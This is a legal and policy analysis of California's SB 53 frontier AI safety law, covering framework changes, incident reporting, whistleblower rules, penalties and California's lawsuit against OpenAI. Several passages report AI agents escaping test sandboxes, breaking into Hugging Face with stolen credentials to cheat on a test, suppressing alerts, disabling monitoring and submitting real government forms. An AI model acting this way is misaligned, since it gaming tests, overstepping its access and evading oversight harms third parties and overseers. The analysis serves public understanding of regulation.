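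The law does not define "material". Deleting a safeguard is clearly a material change and correcting a typing error is not, but clarifications are harder to classify. If OpenAI's system card only explained what the Preparedness Framework had always meant, it did not modify the framework. If it added a condition about autonomy, that was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI would have had to publish the modified framework with a justification.

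The justification has no required content either. The developer doesn't have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one, or that it made the change for safety reasons. It may also redact the justification on the same grounds as the framework. For example, it could announce that it had changed a cyber threshold but withhold the old and new figures if publishing them would help attackers. Illinois auditors will be able to see the unredacted versions.

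A developer can change its framework without giving advance notice, and no state official can refuse the change. By contrast, under New York's act, a developer that wants to send summaries of its internal risk assessments less often than every three months needs the state office to agree to the schedule.

Someone inside the company may be able to block a change to the framework. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee decides, and may do so without the group's participation. The chief executive or the designee also appoints the group's members, so the only real check is the board, which can reverse the decision.

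A developer could choose stricter limits on changing its framework. The framework must describe how the developer revisits and updates it, and that description could include a promise to give 60 days' public notice before weakening any safeguard. The duty to comply would then make the notice period enforceable, including against an attempt to shorten it.

It is reasonable to leave changes to the developer. The same procedure applies when a company strengthens its framework, so a state veto could delay an urgent improvement while officials studied it. Thresholds can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. These arguments support quick changes in general, but they are weaker when a change removes a safeguard just as it begins to burden the developer.

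### Weakening a rule before a release

Suppose a framework bars the release of any model that takes control of 5 or more of 50 simulated company networks. On 1 March, a new model takes control of 12. On 3 March, the managers raise the limit to 20, and on 4 March they release the model. Under SB 53, they have until 2 April to publish the new framework and their justification for the change. Until they publish, the public can read only the old framework, which the release appears to violate.

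Nothing in the text of SB 53 forbids a developer from changing a limit in its framework and acting on the new limit before publishing it. The developer must comply with its framework, and the 30-day period for publishing modifications implies that a modification can exist before the public sees it. The Attorney General could reply that the law requires compliance with a published framework, so the old limit remained binding until the new one was published. The act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a secret amendment defeats the purpose of transparency. It is unclear which argument would win.

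The developer could avoid most of this risk by publishing the new limit and a truthful justification before the release. If the managers wrote that new research had shown 12 networks to be harmless, and no such research existed, they would probably violate the ban on false statements. They could lawfully write that a competitor had released a similar model and that they did not want to lose customers.

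SB 53 has no provision for changing a framework retroactively, so if the managers released the model on 2 March and raised the limit on 3 March, the release would still be a violation.

OpenAI could have used this route for GPT-5.3-Codex by adding an explicit autonomy condition to the safeguards column before the release. Calvin assumed this option existed when he complained that OpenAI had neither admitted to departing from its plan nor updated the plan first. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, likewise said that SB 53 lets a company change its plan "as needed" but forbids it to violate the plan or lie about it. So a developer can lawfully weaken a rule just before a release that would have broken it, as long as it is honest about the change.

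### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic made the best-known change of this kind in February 2026. Gallagher reports that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the commitment to pause development when Anthropic could not meet its safety thresholds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) describes the change more narrowly, saying that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

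Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to TIME by saying that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic leader who helped design the original policy, gave another reason: the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

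Karnofsky's point is a serious argument for letting developers amend their promises. If a promise to pause becomes too damaging for a company to keep, the company may start to interpret its test results so that the promise never applies. If it amends the promise openly, the public at least learns that the safeguard is gone. But Karnofsky's point also supports Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht's 2024 prediction, quoted by Gallagher, that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

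SB 53 does not appear to have restrained Anthropic. The company had published a separate document to comply with the law, so the pledge to pause was probably never part of its legally binding framework. If it had been, Anthropic would have had to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The reasons Kaplan and Karnofsky gave would probably have been enough, because the law does not require the justification to be a good one.

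### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI has no need to amend its framework in order to respond to a less careful rival, because the OpenAI text of April 2025 already contains a competitor clause. The clause applies if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" that it requires in that area, but only after it has rigorously confirmed the rival's release. It must also meet these conditions:

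- it assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the adjustment;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support this claim.

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 99% of attempts to misuse a model for cyberattacks, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block 60%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 70% and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to argue that the extra misuse adds little to the overall risk because attackers could already use the rival's model, but OpenAI itself would assess whether that was true.

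SB 53 does not prohibit a clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards. Using the clause would not change the framework's text, so the 30-day rule and the duty to publish a justification would probably not apply. But the law gives the clause's own conditions some force. If the framework is OpenAI's binding document under SB 53, OpenAI would break its promise to acknowledge the change publicly if it lowered its safeguards in secret, and the Attorney General could sue.

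The conditions may be easier to avoid than they look. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists what its Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The list includes "the baseline risk from other deployments", which the group judges from rival models and the public evidence about their safeguards. The group could therefore take a rival's weak safeguards into account in an ordinary release decision, and that passage does not require OpenAI to disclose this publicly.

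## What must be reported to the public and the state

A developer that breaks its framework or writes a weak one faces consequences only if someone outside the company finds out. SB 53 gives outsiders four ways to find out. The table is based on the enacted text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Channel | Who reports | What they report | To whom and by when | What the public sees |
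|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | On the developer's website, no later than the model's release | The report, apart from any redactions |
| Internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models | California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Nothing |
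| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | The date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Cal OES, within 15 days of discovery; a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Anonymized, aggregated information once a year from 2027 |
| Employee disclosure | Employees who work on these risks, if they choose to | Evidence of a serious danger or a violation of the law | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company; no deadline | Anonymized, aggregated information once a year from 2027 |

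### Transparency reports

When smaller frontier developers release a model, they must disclose only their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of this concerns catastrophic risk. A start-up that trained a frontier model with investors' money could release it without telling the public whether it had tested the model's ability to help people make biological weapons.

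Large developers must also summarize the risk assessments they did under their framework, the results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow the framework for that model. They can put this in a system card.

These summaries can show that a developer has violated its own framework. If a framework bars the release of any model that takes control of 5 or more of 50 simulated networks, and the transparency report for a released model gives the result as 12, readers can see the breach. The summaries can also show that a framework is weak, for example if a model took control of 40 networks and the framework still required no safeguards.

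SB 53 doesn't specify how much detail a summary of the results needs. "The model stayed below our cyber threshold" arguably qualifies, even though readers would learn very little from it if the framework didn't give the threshold. If the statement were untrue, it would probably violate the ban on false statements, but readers would need another source to discover that it was untrue.

In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, critics could compare OpenAI's system card with its framework, but only after the release, because a developer may publish the report at the same time as the model.

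A developer that never releases a model never has to publish a transparency report on it.

### Summaries of internal risk

For models that are not released outside the company, the state relies mainly on the internal-use summaries. Large developers submit them confidentially through the same online portal used for incident reports, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

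The law doesn't list what a summary must contain. It requires a summary of "any assessment", so a developer that assessed nothing in a quarter would have nothing to summarize, although it might be violating its framework. The developer can also replace the three-month schedule with a longer one by notifying Cal OES in writing. The new schedule has to be reasonable, but California officials don't have to approve it.

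Few people will read the internal-use summaries. Cal OES must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know, and the California Public Records Act, which lets people request government documents, does not apply. SB 53 expressly allows officials to share incident reports and employees' disclosures with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that provision does not mention the summaries. The law also requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries.

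There is a good reason for some of this secrecy, since a useful summary might explain how a model got around the company's monitoring, which could help attackers or competitors. The legislature justified the exemption from public records on the ground that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. But outsiders can't use the summaries to check a framework, so the check depends on whether Cal OES has the staff and expertise to notice a problem.

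### Deadlines for incident reports

California gives frontier developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois will allow 72 hours once their laws take effect, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. A developer that discovers an incident at noon on 1 March 2027 will have until noon on 4 March to report it in New York and until 16 March in California.

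An early report may be wrong, and a longer deadline gives the developer more time to find out what happened. But California's form asks for only four short items, and the developer can file an amended report if it learns more, so most of the investigation can wait until after the first report.

An incident in Australia shows the problem with waiting to report. After OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, it took a month to tell the government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that the company later apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

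California's 24-hour rule applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Fischer and Presta describe it more broadly, as covering any accident that poses such a risk. Most kinds of critical safety incident require somebody to have been hurt already. If a developer lost control of a model that was about to shut down a hospital's ventilators, the developer might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anyone until a patient was injured.

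Cal OES may also let developers report under federal rules instead, if those rules are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The federal rules don't have to require any report to California. A developer that chose this route would still violate SB 53 if it broke the federal rules.

In October 2026, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the process. If that process meets California's conditions, Cal OES could accept it in place of reports to the state, which might then learn of some incidents only if federal officials passed the information on.

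### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- **Compromised weights:** someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out of the company, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophic harm:** harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
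- **Deception:** a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

Deception is the only kind of reportable incident that doesn't require actual harm. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) omits it, describing the law as covering only deaths, injuries and the materialization of a catastrophic risk. But CalMatters is right that the threshold for reporting is high.

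If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model and used them to steal $300 million, the developer would probably not have to report the theft, because nobody was injured and the loss was below $1 billion. If a criminal directed a frontier model to attack a hospital and one patient died, the developer would probably not have to report the death either, because the weights were not stolen, the model did what its user wanted, and it did not deceive its developer.

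The developer first decides whether an incident qualifies for reporting. If it files a report, it must explain why the incident qualifies, but it doesn't have to explain a decision not to file. Members of the public can also report incidents, but they would first have to know about them, and Cal OES may choose whether to review their reports.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype it did not plan to release. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, the models found a previously unknown vulnerability in a server that supplied software packages to the test environment. They used it to reach the internet, which the environment was supposed to block.

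The models then used further vulnerabilities and stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that OpenAI had reduced the models' guardrails because it believed they were isolated, and that it later said they had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal". Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July.

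California officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The statute's harm requirements largely explain that conclusion. Fischer and Presta note, in discussing the equivalent European rule, that the attack caused no death, injury or serious harm to property. It therefore did not qualify under SB 53's categories for compromised weights or loss of control, regardless of how much control OpenAI had lost over its agents.

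The attack comes closer to catastrophic harm because the models carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which SB 53 lists among the causes of catastrophic risk. But the damage was far smaller than the definition requires. Even a $2 billion fall in Hugging Face's valuation would not have counted, because SB 53 excludes lost equity value from property damage.

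Deception is the hardest category to dismiss, because the models clearly got past OpenAI's controls. The exception for evaluations does not fit well, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, not to see whether the models would subvert that environment. OpenAI's own account of the increase in risk also helps the case for reporting. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that highly capable agents can "work around technical controls".

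The best argument against reporting is that the models may not have used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Exploiting a flaw in a server is closer to breaking in than to deceiving someone. Using stolen credentials does involve pretending to be someone else, but the models used them to get into Hugging Face, not OpenAI. Cheating on the test might have deceived OpenAI about the models' abilities, but a test score is probably not part of the company's "controls or monitoring". The officials' conclusion is therefore defensible, but a regulator that read the clause more broadly could have reached the opposite one.

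OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* presents the request as a response to this gap. But the current definition of an incident already applies to unreleased models, and Cal OES's form includes a question about internal use. Adding training and evaluation would not have made the July attack reportable unless legislators also dropped the requirement of injury or catastrophic damage. OpenAI's proposal would drop that requirement for some attacks, because developers would have to monitor for conduct that could bypass another company's security and compromise its confidential information.

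New York's shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because its definition of a critical safety incident is essentially the same as California's. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

OpenAI notified the authorities in Europe, although it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act required it to. The EU's AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. California's rules did not provide the state with a similar disclosure from which to start an investigation.

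### What Wiener and the governor said

Pho reports that Scott Wiener thinks Governor Newsom should have accepted the original draft, SB 1047. In September, Wiener and the legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws issued a joint statement in which he called the agents' behaviour "alarming". KTVU reports that the three asked developers to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, verified by third parties, because the technology was likely to move faster than governments could.

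The governor's office did not answer Politico's questions about OpenAI's request in August, according to The Next Web. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to expand reporting to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". He did not claim that SB 53 already covered the attack. He had earlier conceded that the law "does a little, not enough", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation.

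By November, Newsom was citing the gap as a reason for new legislation. The governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped testing environments and exploited vulnerabilities on outside platforms. The accompanying recommendations include wider incident reporting and a 48-hour deadline.

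The public learned of these incidents from sources other than the reports SB 53 requires. GovAI's September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, lists those sources as independent research and disclosures by AI firms, the companies their agents breached, and government evaluators. Such disclosures can be slow. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google told the public nearly two months later, after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment.

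Anthropic, by contrast, voluntarily reported an incident that no injury-based rule would have covered. One of its models was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Hoefer notes that the State Department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. The incident did little harm, but the same failure of containment could be much more serious in a model with access to more dangerous systems. GovAI recommends mandatory reporting of near misses for this reason.

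### Protection for employees

Employees can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 bars every frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for a protected disclosure, and from using a contract or policy to prevent one. The term covers employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That would include someone who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a programmer who happens to see that a colleague has skipped such a test.

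To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information they disclose shows that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Inside the company, the law protects disclosures to the employee's superiors and to any covered colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. Outside it, the law protects disclosures to federal authorities and the Attorney General. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or the public, and it does not name Cal OES among the recipients.

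A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the evidence shows that retaliation probably contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also block the retaliation during the case and make the developer pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins.

Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but not with any officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

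Legislators narrowed the whistleblower protections before they passed the bill. In July 2025, an analysis for the California State Assembly described them as covering "employees and contractors" of large developers, but the enacted text omits contractors and limits the new rights to employees with responsibility for risk. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening safeguards that critics had sought. The governor's advisers seem to agree in part. Their November recommendations include protecting contractors and former employees, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

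The law's text partly answers Winshell. After the final Assembly amendments, California Legislature staff still described SB 53's protections as "enhanced". They add to section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, an older California law that protects employees in general when they report violations of law. SB 53 expressly preserves that older protection for employees its own protections don't cover. The programmer who saw the skipped test could therefore report it to the Attorney General under the older law if the framework required the test.

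That answer works when a developer ignores its framework, but not when the framework is too weak. Suppose the framework never required the test, and the programmer believes the model could help someone make a pathogen. Releasing the model may not break any law, so the programmer may have no violation to report under section 1102.5. A covered employee could still disclose the danger under SB 53, so the late amendments matter most when a developer's framework requires little.

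### Official figures for 2026

California does not appear to have published an official count of the incident reports or whistleblower reports it received in 2026. SB 53 requires annual reports from 1 January 2027, with Cal OES covering incidents and the Attorney General covering employees' disclosures. The state's register entry for the incident report, Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows that due date and no filing so far.

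Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI in November over the July attack, called it one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those incidents are allegations about OpenAI's conduct, and the figure does not count reports filed under SB 53. The statutory definition excludes most breakouts in which nobody is hurt, so the first Cal OES report could list no incidents for a year in which the governor spoke of dozens.

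## Penalties, enforcement and the federal challenge

A large developer that breaks its framework, conceals an incident or lies about its safeguards risks a fine under SB 53. The maximum fine is small for a company of that size, and the penalty section does not authorize courts to stop a release. California relied on much older laws when it sued a developer in November 2026 over its safety practices.

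### Who can sue, and for how much

The penalty clause, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, applies when a large frontier developer does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send the state a compliant document;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own framework.

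The fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Some descriptions of SB 53 give the maximum as $10 million, probably because an earlier version of the bill did. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the cut to $1 million among the changes legislators made to address opposition.

In the same round of changes, legislators raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The maximum fine for the smallest company covered fell from 10% of a year's revenue in the earlier version of the bill to 0.2% in the enacted law.

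Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty under SB 53, so San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, can't seek a fine if the Attorney General decides not to. By contrast, California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4* also lets city attorneys and county counsel enforce a neighbouring AI law.

The penalty clause does not cover smaller frontier developers, although SB 53 requires them to report incidents and forbids them from making false statements about catastrophic risk. A start-up with revenue below $500 million that concealed an incident would break the law but face no fine under this section.

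In New York, the Attorney General will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In Illinois, the duty to follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028.

These sums are tiny for the leading developers. Anthropic said in May 2026 that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year. At that rate, it would take in California's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation in about 11 minutes, and New York's $3 million in about 34. Revenue is not profit, and a lawsuit also brings legal fees and bad publicity. But even a fine of 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue would be $470 million, 470 times California's maximum.

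### What counts as one violation

SB 53 caps the fine for each violation but doesn't define what one violation is, so the total depends heavily on how a court counts them. For most of the listed violations, the wording suggests a natural unit, such as a document, a statement or an incident. A developer that falsely claims in a system card, a blog post and an interview that it followed its framework has arguably made three false statements and could owe up to $3 million.

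Failing to comply with a framework has no obvious unit. Suppose a framework promises an outside test before every release, and the developer releases two models without one. Each model is available for 90 days before the test takes place. A court could count the violations in at least three ways:

| One violation for each | Violations | Maximum in California | Maximum in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
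| Framework that the developer fails to follow | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Model released without the test | 2 | $2 million | $4 million |
| Day that each untested model is available | 180 | $180 million | $538 million |

The New York figures are based on the assumption that every violation after the first counts as a later violation, even if no court has yet penalized the developer.

California's maximum fine differs by a factor of 180 between the first and last rows, while restoring the $10 million cap would change it only by a factor of 10. Even $180 million is less than a day and a half of revenue at Anthropic's stated rate.

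A court would probably not count violations by the day. California's legislators know how to write such a rule, since the neighbouring law makes each day a "discrete violation" with a fine of $5,000, but they left it out of SB 53. They also cut the maximum fine by 90%, to $1 million, and are unlikely to have meant it to accumulate daily. The Attorney General could reply that SB 53 directs courts to interpret it liberally, and that the public is exposed to an untested model for as long as it is available. Counting each release separately seems the most likely compromise, because each release involves a separate decision to ignore the framework.

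Fortune (2026) wrote that the alleged violation involving GPT-5.3-Codex could expose OpenAI to "millions of dollars in fines". For fines to reach that level over a single release, a court would have to find several violations, such as the release itself and more than one false statement about it. The Attorney General does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53, so no court has had to decide how to count violations.

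### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The state's first major case over the safety of frontier models began with the July attack on Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and then subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI said publicly that it looked forward to continuing to work with Bonta's office and would provide information about the incident.

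California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. He also alleges that it refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

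Bonta mainly alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from. According to the complaint, OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during training and experiments. The complaint also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

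The complaint also describes attacks on code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases containing health information. In another incident, OpenAI's experimental agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside the company. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that Bonta cited a report by OpenAI that agents it used internally had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring.

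Bonta alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The figure is stronger evidence than an outsider's estimate because it comes from the company. However, IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that these were cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. An agent that briefly left its test environment and did nothing else might count as one of the reported cases.

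The first of the state's two claims is under the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. He alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient.

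The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that interferes with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. Traditional examples are polluting a river or blocking a road. Bonta argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet-connected system at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. The nuisance claim doesn't require harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk under SB 53.

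Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged violations and test its models safely. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that safe testing would involve monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Bonta also seeks the return of money or property acquired through unfair competition, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a civil penalty of $2,500 against each defendant for each violation.

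The total penalty here also depends on how the court counts violations. If it treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. If it found that a misleading assurance had reached 10,000 customers and counted each customer separately, they would owe $50 million. Complying with a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost more than either sum.

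OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI for a problem all the major AI developers have recognized. He told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals.

Other developers, including Google and Anthropic, have had similar incidents. This may help OpenAI argue that its precautions were reasonable for the industry at the time, but it would not show that its assurances were true. OpenAI's better argument is that the tests were valuable because they measured how well its models could hack, which developers need to know to decide which safeguards a model requires. Bonta answers that OpenAI could have run the same tests in a more secure environment.

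The state still has to prove the allegations in its complaint. No court has ruled on them, and no substantive filings appear to have followed.

### The role of SB 53 in the case

Bonta did not seek the penalty in SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisances. The $2,500 penalty he requests is separate from SB 53's $1 million maximum.

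SB 53 could still support the first claim, because a business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it violates another law. Reports of the case do not mention this use of SB 53. The Los Angeles Times describes the alleged practices as "unfair" or "fraudulent", and IBTimes UK mentions misleading statements and unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Breaking into a computer system is illegal under other laws, so the state has a more obvious basis for calling the conduct unlawful, and SB 53 seems to be at most a secondary one.

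The choice makes sense given how narrow SB 53 is. California officials had said the Hugging Face attack did not meet its threshold for incident reports, which made it difficult to bring a case for failing to report. If OpenAI broke its internal policies, as alleged, it would have violated SB 53 only if those policies were part of its published framework. OpenAI could also argue that a promise about secure testing environments concerned smaller risks than those covered by SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

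The older law also offers a more useful remedy. A $1 million fine would punish one past violation, but an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law could require OpenAI to monitor its agents from now on. If the company disobeyed, it would be in contempt of court.

Even so, the suit shows how documents published under SB 53 could expose developers to more liability than its penalty clause suggests. The deception claim is based on OpenAI's public assurances about safety, and SB 53 requires developers to keep publishing statements of this kind. If a developer writes in its framework, "We monitor every agent during testing," but its logs show that it left 30 agents unmonitored, the Attorney General could seek a fine under SB 53 for breaking the framework and also argue under the Unfair Competition Law that the sentence misled customers. A vaguer sentence would carry much less risk under either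 law.

Private groups can also use the Unfair Competition Law, although they generally have to show that they lost money or property. On 12 November 2026, four days before Bonta sued, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen and the Heat Initiative, asked the same court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The groups are asking for far more than SB 53 requires.

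Other states have also turned to general laws. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. The motion was still pending in November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, seeking an order to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes Bonta's case as the first by a state over the cyberattacks, and reports that several other attorneys general are investigating.

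These suits have a serious drawback as a way to regulate AI. Judges would have to decide case by case what safe testing requires, using evidence from opposing experts, and developers would learn the standard only after harm had occurred. Under SB 53, a developer at least knows in advance which document it will be judged by.

### Attempts to override state laws

Congress can override, or preempt, state laws on AI. The first major attempt, a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state laws about AI and automated decision-making, failed in July 2025. Supporters of preemption tried again that November through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

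California Attorney General Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general in opposing the second attempt. The coalition included the attorneys general of New York, Illinois and Republican states such as Utah and Tennessee. In *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, he argued that state enforcement protects people while federal lawmakers work on their own rules. Congress left the provision out of the defence bill.

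In December 2025, President Trump acted without Congress by signing an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome, including any that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband funding.

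Supporters of preemption argue that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China catch up. This argument is weaker against the framework laws than against state AI laws in general, because the three laws are similar enough for a developer to write one framework for all of them.

California's SB 53 similarly overrides local rules adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The legislature evidently also thought a single set of rules was worth having, but wanted the state to write it.

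An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the Justice Department would need a legal argument that a judge accepts. Apart from free speech, the order suggests two. One is that a state law conflicts with existing federal law, but Congress has passed no safety law for frontier models that SB 53 could conflict with. The other is that a state law unconstitutionally interferes with commerce between states. This argument is also weak against SB 53, which treats developers the same wherever they are based. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California animal-welfare law that relied on the law's effects on farmers in other states.

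The order does not seem to have deterred the states. New York and Illinois both completed their laws after Trump signed it, and California's governor has since looked for ways to strengthen SB 53. No court appears to have struck down any part of the three laws.

Congress remains a greater threat to the framework laws than the executive order. Swenson reports that Democrats won back control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and are stressing the need to regulate AI. A ban on state laws with nothing to replace them therefore looks less likely than it did in 2025. But Congress could still preempt the framework laws in a stricter federal law. According to Reuters, some federal lawmakers have proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits. If such a bill overrode state law, developers might no longer have to follow SB 53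 but face independent audits that California never required.

Preemption might not stop suits like Bonta's. The 2025 ban targeted state laws that address AI, whereas the Unfair Competition Law applies to businesses of every kind. Depending on how Congress worded a new ban, California could still sue a developer for misleading the public about safety even if it could no longer enforce SB 53.

### The free-speech argument

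The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. A developer could argue that SB 53 forces it to publish opinions about whether its products might kill people or cause $1 billion in damage. Courts are fairly lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about what it sells, such as the ingredients in food, but much stricter when the state requires it to give its views on a controversial subject.

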